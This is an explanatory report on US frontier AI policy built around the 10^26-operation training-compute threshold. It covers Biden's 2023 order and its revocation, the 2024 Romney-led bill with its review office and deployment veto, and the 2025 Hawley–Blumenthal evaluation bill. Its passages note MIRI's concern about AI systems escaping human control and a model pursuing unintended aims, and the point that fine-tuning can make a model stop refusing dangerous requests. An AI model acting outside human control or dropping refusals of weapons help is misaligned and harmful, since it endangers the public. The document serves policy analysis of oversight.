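# Training-compute thresholds in the frontier AI bills of the 2025 US Congress

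## What a training-compute threshold is, and why Washington turned against it in 2025

A training-compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The usual figure in US policy is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. President Joe Biden put that figure into an executive order in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and for the rest of that year the White House and much of Congress treated AI rules mostly as an obstacle to competing with China. A few members of Congress kept proposing duties tied to the same figure. The chief proposal was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have the Department of Energy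 evaluate models above the threshold.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Floating point is the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers advertise in operations per second.

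A language model is, at bottom, a very long list of learned numbers called parameters or weights. The developer's computers feed the model text in pieces called tokens (often a short word, or part of a long one), compare its guess at the next token with the real one, and nudge the weights so that later guesses improve. Guessing takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the nudge means running back through the model in the other direction at roughly twice the cost, so about four more. That makes six, and the total is roughly:

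C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats it as the field's common approximation.

The 10^26 line does not correspond to any particular size of model. A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) reaches it when trained on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13), because 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 is almost exactly 10^26. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves the total unchanged. A model with 70 billion parameters would also reach the line if its developer trained it on about 238 trillion tokens.

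The formula leaves out some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of text the model takes in at once, which was small for the models in the 2020 paper. Most models are so far from the threshold that these details don't matter, but for a model close to it, the counting convention can decide whether the law applies. Chips commonly do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and a company that counted the step as one operation would report half the compute of a company that counted it as two. To prevent this discrepancy, the Department of Commerce specified in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that the combined step counts as two.

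### Why officials chose compute

Governments want to know how dangerous an AI model is, but there is no agreed way to measure that, so they use a proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which entities above a fixed value of some quantity get more scrutiny than those below it. The quantity could be users, revenue or test scores. In practice, up to January 2025, most AI-specific thresholds were based on training compute. Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act.

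*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the fullest defense of that choice. They argue that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, that it can be quantified, that outsiders can verify it, and that it is available early. Early availability is a large advantage because capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. A developer sets the number of parameters and tokens when planning a training run, so it can calculate the total compute before the run ends and usually before it begins.

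Compute is also expensive, so a threshold as high as 10^26 operations leaves small companies alone, which legislators like. When Commerce officials had to judge in 2024 whether their draft rule would hurt small businesses, they estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. They defined a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue.

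Heim and Koessler do not oversell the idea. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look and not what their developers must then do about them. (Whether 10^26 is the right place for the filter is a separate dispute.)

### The 2023 order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) relies on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or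 public health.

The companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they were protecting the training process from attack. They also had to report who held the model weights and how they protected those weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model, such as help with biological weapons or with finding software flaws. Section 4.2 required developers to report this information, but it did not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model.

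The threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write its own technical definition of the models covered, which it was to keep up to date. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 4.2 gives no reason for either figure. Biden's order also used 10^26 provisionally in a part about foreign hackers, to identify when a foreign customer's training run on rented American cloud computers should be reported to the government.

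Owners of large computing clusters had a separate reporting duty, and its threshold was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. A real run would take longer because clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum speed.

On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office better known for export controls, proposed making the reporting regular. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Officials estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all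 companies, or about the work of two and a half full-time employees. They also noted that the threshold exceeded the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule would apply mainly to future models.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, with a single line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda (Federal Register, 2025). The document's opening paragraphs cover diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI, so it contains no argument against compute thresholds or any other part of Biden's AI policy.

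The argument began to take shape three days later, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that obstructed this policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant every exemption they could in the meantime. People often credit this second order with the revocation, as Trump did in December 2025. But in his letter to the Speaker of the House, included in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he attributed it to the order of January 20.

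In July 2025, six months after the order was revoked, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described 10^26 as having become a standard for extra scrutiny.

### The competitiveness argument

The administration set out its reasoning that same month in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser. They assume that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which they compare to the space race. The country with the largest AI ecosystem, they write, will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They argue that private companies build AI and "onerous" rules slow them down, so the government should remove those rules. They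 quote Vice President JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris in February that such rules would protect incumbents as well as paralyze a promising technology.

Most of their recommendations on regulation follow from this. They want agencies to look for federal rules that hinder AI and repeal or revise them, consider a state's AI laws before sending it AI-related money, and revisit Federal Trade Commission cases from the Biden years. They also recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can temporarily try out AI tools under relaxed rules.

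America's AI Action Plan says only that the 2023 order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is the right verb, because 5,000 hours of paperwork a year, spread over some of the richest companies in the world, would be hard to call onerous in itself. The objection is to where the reporting would lead. The small initial burden does little to answer that objection, since many heavy regulatory systems began with simple paperwork.

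The plan is less hostile to government testing than its tone suggests. Near the end, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within Commerce, evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) "in partnership with" the developers. This is close to what Hawley and Blumenthal would ask of the Department of Energy two months later, but the plan's recommendation has no threshold and doesn't require any developer to take part.

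In December 2025 Trump applied the same reasoning to the states. He declared in an order (Federal Register, 2025) that to win the race, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objected that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some state laws push ideological bias into models, citing a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination; and that some reach beyond the state's borders. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered worst. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money.

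Trump most wanted preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which an executive order cannot achieve by itself. So he also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would create a "minimally burdensome" national standard but leave alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The order does not rule out federal duties on developers, and it directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This could give supporters of compute thresholds a narrow opening.

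The clearest short case against regulation is *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Adam Thierer's testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025. Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, argues that Congress let the internet be "born free" in the 1990s, and that American companies came to lead nearly every part of the digital economy, which supported 8.9 million jobs by 2022. Europe, he says, regulated heavily and fell behind. American developers now face both European rules and the demands of states like California, with more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in under five months. In his view, someone starting a company in a dorm room cannot cope with hundreds of conflicting definitions and liability threats, and China gains from every delay. He therefore wants Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation, as it once did on discriminatory internet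 taxes. The House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium at the time, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* recounts. Thierer argues that consumers would still be protected under a moratorium because civil rights law, product liability and the law on deceptive practices already cover AI.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a federal compute threshold. The founder in the dorm room will not use 10^26 operations to train anything, and a single federal rule is not a patchwork. Vance's point about incumbents is also much weaker here, because a threshold this high burdens the incumbents and almost nobody else. Thierer was mostly talking about the states, though, and he accepts that Congress can add rules as part of a national framework.

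Two of his points do apply here. One is that existing law is enough. But product liability and consumer protection law mostly take effect after someone has been hurt, whereas reporting and testing are meant to reveal a danger before the model is released. Thierer is probably right if the worst harms from AI are the ordinary kind that courts can compensate, but a lawsuit is not much use after an attack with a biological weapon. His other point is about the race with China, and its strength depends on how much a duty on a dozen or so companies would slow them down. Thierer offers no estimate, and his evidence from Europe concerns regulation of the whole digital sector.

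The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) records Republican senators taking up the same theme at a hearing in September 2025. Ted Budd of North Carolina recalled that many had feared Biden's order was "an over-regulatory, European styled approach" that would suffocate start-ups and let China gain ground. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chairman, added that the country that leads in AI will shape how the world governs it, and that a Chinese victory would risk an order built on surveillance and coercion. The Democrats present did not reject the idea of a race. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin wanted "clear guardrails", but she also argued that the administration was itself hurting American competitiveness by canceling more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in medical research grants.

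In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (May 2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein described a split in these years between people who wanted testing before release and people who wanted dominance, with each side assuming that more testing meant less dominance. They thought the split was ending because the administration had begun to take the cybersecurity risks of new models seriously. The next month, Trump signed an order on advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing, and notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked.

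### How a bill moves through the Senate

Biden's threshold could disappear in a day because it rested on an executive order. A threshold in a statute would be much harder to remove, but it is also much harder to enact. After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills stop there. The committee's chairman controls the agenda and so decides, in practice, whether a bill gets a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full Senate. In 2025, Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, where many technology bills go.

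After a Senate bill clears committee, the majority leader decides whether it gets floor time. Any senator can then prolong the debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, although passing the bill afterwards takes only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a bill that all of them supported still needed seven more votes to end debate. The House must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Sponsors can sometimes get around an unwilling committee chairman by attaching their text to a bill Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Bills expire if they have not become law when the two-year Congress ends, which for those introduced in 2025 is January 3, 2027.

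## The forerunner: the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024

On December 19, 2024, a month before Trump revoked Biden's order, five senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which would have put the order's 10^26 figure into statute. Biden had only required companies to report on their models, but the bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department that could forbid a company to release one. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican in his last weeks in the Senate, led the group. The other sponsors were Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, both Democrats; and Angus King, a Maine independent.

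### The April framework

All of them except Hassan had published a plan eight months earlier, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), took the 10^26 figure from Biden's order and called for regulators to revisit it regularly. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify an overseer before starting a training run and would need a license before releasing the model. The licenses would come in tiers, so a developer with a low-risk model might get permission to publish the weights, while one with a riskier model might have to limit it to vetted customers.

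The senators initially left open who the overseer should be, but later chose the Commerce Department. The other options were the Department of Energy, an entirely new agency, and a new body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several agencies jointly review foreign investments for security risks. In Energy's favor, the senators cited its expertise in high-performance computing, its oversight of the national laboratories and its experience with classified information.

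In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Reed's office invited comments by May 17. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, replied on the last day. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the effort but objected that the senators had concentrated on misuse. MIRI argued that an autonomous system that people cannot control could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning users.

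The senators mostly did not take this advice. Under their bill, the new office could require developers to test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend). That description is generous, because red-team testers could look for "undesirable system behaviors" only where these had some connection to the five listed risks. The study of "unforeseen challenges" that the office had to send Congress every two years might have covered loss of control in general.

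### Which models and which data centers

The bill's main duties attach to a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model", which has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It is either broadly capable, general-purpose and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks, or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
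- Users in the United States can access it.

The bill's alternative for specialized models adds less coverage than it seems to, because the senators dropped the lower threshold that Biden's order had set for biological models. A narrow biology model would have needed a thousand times as much training compute to fall under the bill as under the order.

The condition about American users brings in foreign developers who offer their models in the United States. But nobody outside the company can use a model that is still in training or waiting for release, so on a literal reading the model isn't covered yet, even though much of the bill concerns that period. The sponsors could easily have avoided this by explicitly including models that a developer means to offer to Americans. A court would probably read the condition that way anyway, given the bill's evident purpose.

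The Secretary of Commerce would have reported to Congress at least every two years on whether the definition needed changing, given what models could do by then, but only Congress could have changed it.

S. 5616 has a different trigger for data centers. It covers a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second, the same speed Biden had used for computing clusters. The definition also refers to machines linked by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second for training covered models.

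This trigger is based on the hardware's maximum computing speed, which an owner can calculate from the specifications before anyone trains a model in the building. A model's total training compute, by contrast, depends on how fast the machines actually run and for how long.

A developer could therefore train a covered model in a data center too small to require reporting. A data center with a tenth of the required capacity, or 10^19 operations per second, would perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a huge data center that only runs finished models for customers, because the wording about training may apply to every data center or only to the networked machines. The sponsors also did not specify which number format to use when counting operations. Chips process short numbers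 faster than long ones, so a data center near the threshold could be covered under one format but not another.

### Duties before release

Data center owners had the lightest duty. They would have to tell the office where the facility was and who owned it, but not what ran inside it.

The bill would have required cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to check the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. It identifies the chips by their export-control categories. At a minimum, providers and sellers would have had to collect each customer's name, internet address (if any) and ultimate owners, and the place where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to keep records and report customers or deals that might threaten national security. But the bill counts any company organized under American law as a "United States person", even if its parent is foreign,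 so a seller would not have had to run these checks on a Chinese firm's American subsidiary.

Developers had two continuing duties and would report to the new office on both. First, they would follow cybersecurity standards to prevent the theft of model weights. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write or select these standards with help from the National Security Agency and others. Second, developers would follow the office's own standards for red-teaming and related techniques. Those could cover how a developer chose and processed its training data, since leaving out certain material can make a model less useful for making bioweapons.

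The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, which means training it a little further, usually for a particular job. Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch. Suppose a large company published the weights of a covered model and a ten-person start-up fine-tuned it to read legal contracts. Read literally, the bill would make the start-up a covered developer too, with the same security and testing duties. The sponsors may not have intended this, since they wrote elsewhere in the bill that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. But the definition weakens the usual argument for a high threshold, which is that it does not burden small companies.

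The bill left out the April framework's requirement that developers give notice before training a model. The office might still have learned of a model from its developer's reports on the standards.

### The review office and its veto

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office was to open within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and most of its standards and procedures were due within a year. Its head would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with a background in national security. Eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would help the office compete with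 AI companies for staff. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

Before deploying a covered model, a company would run an evaluation designed by the office. Senator Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, calls it a "take-home test". The evaluation would measure the model against a baseline of how capable a person would be of creating one of the five kinds of threat without any covered model. This is sensible, since a model that only repeats widely available information adds little danger. But the baseline includes whatever help people can get from models below the threshold. As those models improve, the baseline rises, and a new model could pass partly because weaker ones had already made the dangerous knowledge easy to get.

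The company would then send its results with a written notice, and the Under Secretary could choose whether to open a review. A review could last up to 90 days from when the office accepted the notice, and the company would have to provide any further materials the office considered necessary. Officials would score the company's results against a standard rubric and decide whether its safeguards were sufficient.

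The Under Secretary could prohibit the model's deployment if they found that it still posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security from any of the five threats. Bias, job losses and copyright were not grounds for refusal. The company would get an explanation and could either ask the office for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The office or the Secretary would then have another 90 days to decide. The bill has no clause on challenging a prohibition in court. Senators discussed a similar power in September 2026, and their draft did allow court challenges, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

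The bill's main weakness is that it does not require a company to wait while a review is under way. It forbids the deployment of a model that the Under Secretary "has prohibited", so a company that had done its evaluation and sent its notice could apparently release the model immediately. A later prohibition would still be useful if the model ran only on the company's own servers, because the company could switch off access. It would come too late if the company had published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The Secretary of Commerce might have closed this gap by using the power to issue regulations on timelines, but the statute itself ought to include a waiting period, since the office's purpose is to review models before release.

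Hassan's office also lists a "presumption of approval" among the bill's provisions. The text does not contain that phrase or any instruction to the Under Secretary to favor approval in doubtful cases. The effect would have been similar in practice, because a company could go ahead without permission unless the Under Secretary acted. The April framework was much stricter and would have required a license for every frontier model. The bill also dropped the framework's tiers, so the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment but had no explicit power to approve a limited release.

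Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The Under Secretary would have to impose a civil fine of up to $1 million a day for any violation of the act or its regulations. The fines would apply to data center owners and chip sellers as well as developers. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law.

### Safety as a way to stay ahead

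The sponsors described the plan differently in December than they had in April, before the presidential election. Its title changed from mitigating extreme risks to preserving American dominance. In April, Romney spoke of dangers to national security "and our humanity at large", but he left out humanity when he repeated the sentence in December. In the April press release, the sponsors hoped the domestic industry would "maintain an advantage" over foreign adversaries, and in the December release they wanted it to remain "dominant". Romney also offered the December proposal as a starting point for the incoming administration.

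The argument had already appeared in April. In the bill's findings, the sponsors cite warnings from defense, intelligence and energy officials that advanced AI could help terrorists or hostile states develop weapons. The sponsors conclude that the government should address these extreme risks while making sure that American companies keep their lead. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), from Senator King's office, identifies King as co-chair of a commission on cyber defense. He described the aim as staying "one step ahead" of new technologies.

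The dominance rationale fits some of the provisions. A foreign government that steals the weights of an American model gets the benefit of the training without paying for it, so a security standard directly protects the American lead. Identity checks on foreign buyers of chips and cloud computing protect it in much the same way. The review of new models is harder to justify on these grounds, because a company that waited for the result could lose three months while a Chinese competitor with no American users would face no delay. Preventing an attack with a biological weapon would easily justify a three-month delay, but that is a safety argument and has little to do with dominance. The sponsors responded to the problem of delay by keeping the review narrow, with five risks, a deadline and a high threshold.

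Advocates of AI safety rules welcomed the bill. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Jason Green-Lowe called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI.

### Fifteen days in Congress

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after the bill was introduced. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, records no other action on the bill in its *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. The sponsors can't have expected a vote in that time, over Christmas, and were leaving a text for the next Congress to take up.

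Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day. John Curtis, his Republican successor, joined the Commerce Committee, where Moran also had a seat under Cruz's chairmanship, according to the committee's 2025 membership list. Moran was well placed to revive the bill, and Reed, King and Hassan were still in the Senate, but none of the four appears to have reintroduced it in 2025. Moran's later AI bills dealt with education and with training for small businesses. The FRONTIER Act revived the idea of a dedicated Under Secretary in July 2026, with "Security" in place of "Safety" in the job title, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office.

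The 10^26 threshold returned to the Senate sooner, with new sponsors. Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as his only co-sponsor. Their bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate models.

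## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: whom it covers and what it demands

Every duty the Hawley–Blumenthal bill places on AI companies is in section 4, which is fewer than 200 words long. Section 3 defines the terms. Both sections leave a lot unsettled, which matters because the sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote a year later, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

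### What counts as an advanced system

The bill's duties apply to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which the text published by the U.S. Congress defines as an AI system trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The wording is nearly identical to Biden's 2023 executive order, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes.

The 2024 bill's definition also depended on whether a model was general-purpose or suited to weapons work, and whether Americans could use it. S. 2938 uses only the compute threshold, so it would also cover a weather-forecasting model trained with that much compute. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

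The sponsors define "computing power" separately, as "the processing power and other electronic resources used to train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. It is odd that the definition includes running a model, which is different from training it. Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters using 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. For each token, running it takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 operations in total. If it processes a trillion tokens a day, it performs another 5 × 10^25 operations in 25 days. If those operations counted, the model would cross the threshold in its first month on the market without having changed.

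A court would probably reject that reading, since the system must have been "trained using" the operations. Some operations within training are harder to classify. Developers often have a model generate many attempts at a problem, score the attempts, and train it on the results. Generating the attempts requires running the model, which can use a lot of compute. The broad definition suggests that these operations count, which seems right, but a developer just under the threshold could argue that they don't.

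The bill also has no counting convention like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the thresholds in the three jurisdictions it compares all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't explicitly require developers to report those figures. The Secretary could ask a developer for its total, but would first have to know that the developer had a model that might meet the threshold.

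The bill also has no rule for adding up successive training runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations in the spring and trains it further with 4 × 10^25 in the fall. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the bill's threshold. But the company could call the fall version a new system, built from an existing model with only 4 × 10^25 operations of training.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, addresses this problem by counting compute from later fine-tuning and other modifications toward the same 10^26 figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, as the National Law Review notes, the same day Hawley introduced his bill.

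### Who counts as a developer

A covered developer is any person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system meant for commerce across state or national borders. Someone who has only taken steps to start a training run can also count, and one model could have several covered developers. In federal law "person" normally includes individuals as well as companies, so on a literal reading an engineer who writes part of the code has the same duties as the employer. Nobody is likely to enforce the bill that way, but the sponsors could have ruled out that reading with a few words.

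"Owns" is also broad. It clearly covers a company that buys a finished model from the firm that trained it. It is less clear whether someone who downloads published weights owns the system or just has a copy of it.

The most troublesome phrase is "substantially modifies", which the sponsors do not define. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens of medical records. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × 10^21 operations, about one 17,000th of the threshold. The model already exceeded the threshold when the firm downloaded it, so whether the bill covers the firm depends on whether the change is substantial. The change is tiny in compute but could greatly affect what the model does, especially if the firm has trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Compute and behavior are both reasonable measures, and the firm would have to guess which one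 the Department of Energy would use.

The 2024 bill had a similar problem with fine-tuning. The word "substantially" in S. 2938 is an improvement because it excludes at least trivial changes. But the bill has no revenue floor to protect a small firm that misjudges whether its changes are substantial. By contrast, a 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*.

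The bill has no research exemption. A university that trained a model above the threshold would have the same duties as a company, unless it could show that the model was not for use in commerce. Few universities could pay for such a large training run today, so the omission matters more for academics who modify other people's models.

The commerce requirement probably excludes very little. The sponsors borrow their definition of interstate and foreign commerce from the federal firearms laws, and any AI service sold across state lines would meet it. The government could also argue that "foreign commerce" covers a developer abroad that offers its model to Americans, though it would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no American office.

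### What counts as deployment

Under the bill, to deploy a system is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". This specifically includes releasing an open-source system.

The phrase about custody could describe where the users are or where the system is. If it refers to the users, a chatbot on the company's own servers is deployed as soon as the public can use it. If it refers to the system, the same chatbot is never deployed, because its weights stay with the company. The second reading would exempt most commercial AI. The sponsors can't have meant that, given that Blumenthal introduced the bill by complaining about companies that had "rushed to market", but a lawyer could still argue for it based on the bill's wording.

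On the first reading, the definition of deployment has no minimum number of users and no exception for trials, so a company that lets even one outside customer try an unfinished model has deployed it. Use by the company's own staff doesn't count, however much they rely on the model. Theft doesn't count either, because deployment has to be an action by the developer.

### What the Secretary may ask for

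Covered developers have two duties. They must participate in the Energy Department's evaluation program, and they must give the Secretary, on request, the materials and information "necessary to carry out the program". The sponsors list what this may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights or other adjustable parameters
- the "interface engine or other implementation" of the system
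- detailed information about its training, architecture or other aspects

The sponsors do not explain "interface engine". It may be a slip for "inference engine", the usual name for the software that runs a trained model.

This is a far bigger demand than the Biden administration's. Companies had to tell that administration who held their model weights and how they protected them. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could ask for the weights themselves. With the weights, the code and the software that runs them, the department could operate the model without the developer's help. That would be an advantage over outside testers, who often have to work through the same interface as customers. But giving the department copies of the country's most valuable models would also create one more place where a spy could steal them, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

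The bill's only limit on a request is the word "necessary". It includes no procedure for objecting that a request goes too far. It also does not address training data that contains personal information or that a developer has licensed under a contract that forbids sharing it.

The bill does not protect trade secrets, but other federal laws give them some protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and another law makes it a crime for officials to disclose them without authorization. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on a chemical security blog, is therefore partly wrong to complain that nothing would stop the department from sharing what it received, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act.

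But those laws are general, and a program that collects whole models needs its own rules. The bill has no clause on which other agencies may see the materials, what outside evaluators must promise before getting access, or when the department must return or destroy its copies. Coyle is right that the sponsors should have dealt with this.

### The ban does not depend on passing a test

Under section 4(b), no person may deploy an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) contains only the two duties above: to take part and to hand over what the Secretary requests. A developer that refused to hand over its training data, for example, could not release even a harmless model. The department would test the model and write the developer a report on its risks, but S. 2938 gives the Secretary no power to block a release because of what the report contains,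 so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test.

The 2024 bill would have allowed officials to prohibit a model they judged too risky. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require much more of developers, while leaving much less to officials' discretion.

Several press reports described a stricter bill than the one the senators introduced. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that developers would pay for each day it operated without "government clearance". The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require clearance. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) likewise reported that models would need "testing and approval before deployment". Biometric Update's *Bill before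 Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* correctly described deployment as conditional on compliance, but later referred to "pre-market approvals".

Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* makes the largest error, claiming that the department could nationalize a developer's technology if it thought harmful incidents were likely enough. The program would only propose options for dealing with superintelligence, and the sponsors mention nationalization as one of them. Taking over a company would require some other legal authority.

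Other accounts were closer. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), based on the sponsors' memo, reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that developers hand over information only if the department requests it. Senator Hawley's office left out that condition in its press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), which said developers must submit product information before deploying. MacKenzie wrote in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would submit their systems for testing before deployment, which is a fair guess at what participation would involve but is not in section 4.

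The critics have a point about how the program might work in practice. Reason quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had advised the Trump administration on technology, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The Secretary would have no legal veto, but the bill does not define "participate", so the department could decide that a developer has not participated until testing is over. The testing has no deadline, whereas the 2024 bill capped a review at 90 days. The Secretary may also make any number of requests, so an official who disliked a model could keep asking for more material. The developer could sue, but the model might be out of date before a judge ruled.

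So the bill gives the department a power to delay that it could abuse. Setting a deadline for testing and defining participation would remove most of the problem without weakening the duty to disclose.

### At least a million dollars a day

Anyone who violates the disclosure duty or the deployment ban "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". The bill states no maximum, whereas the 2024 bill capped the penalty at $1 million a day.

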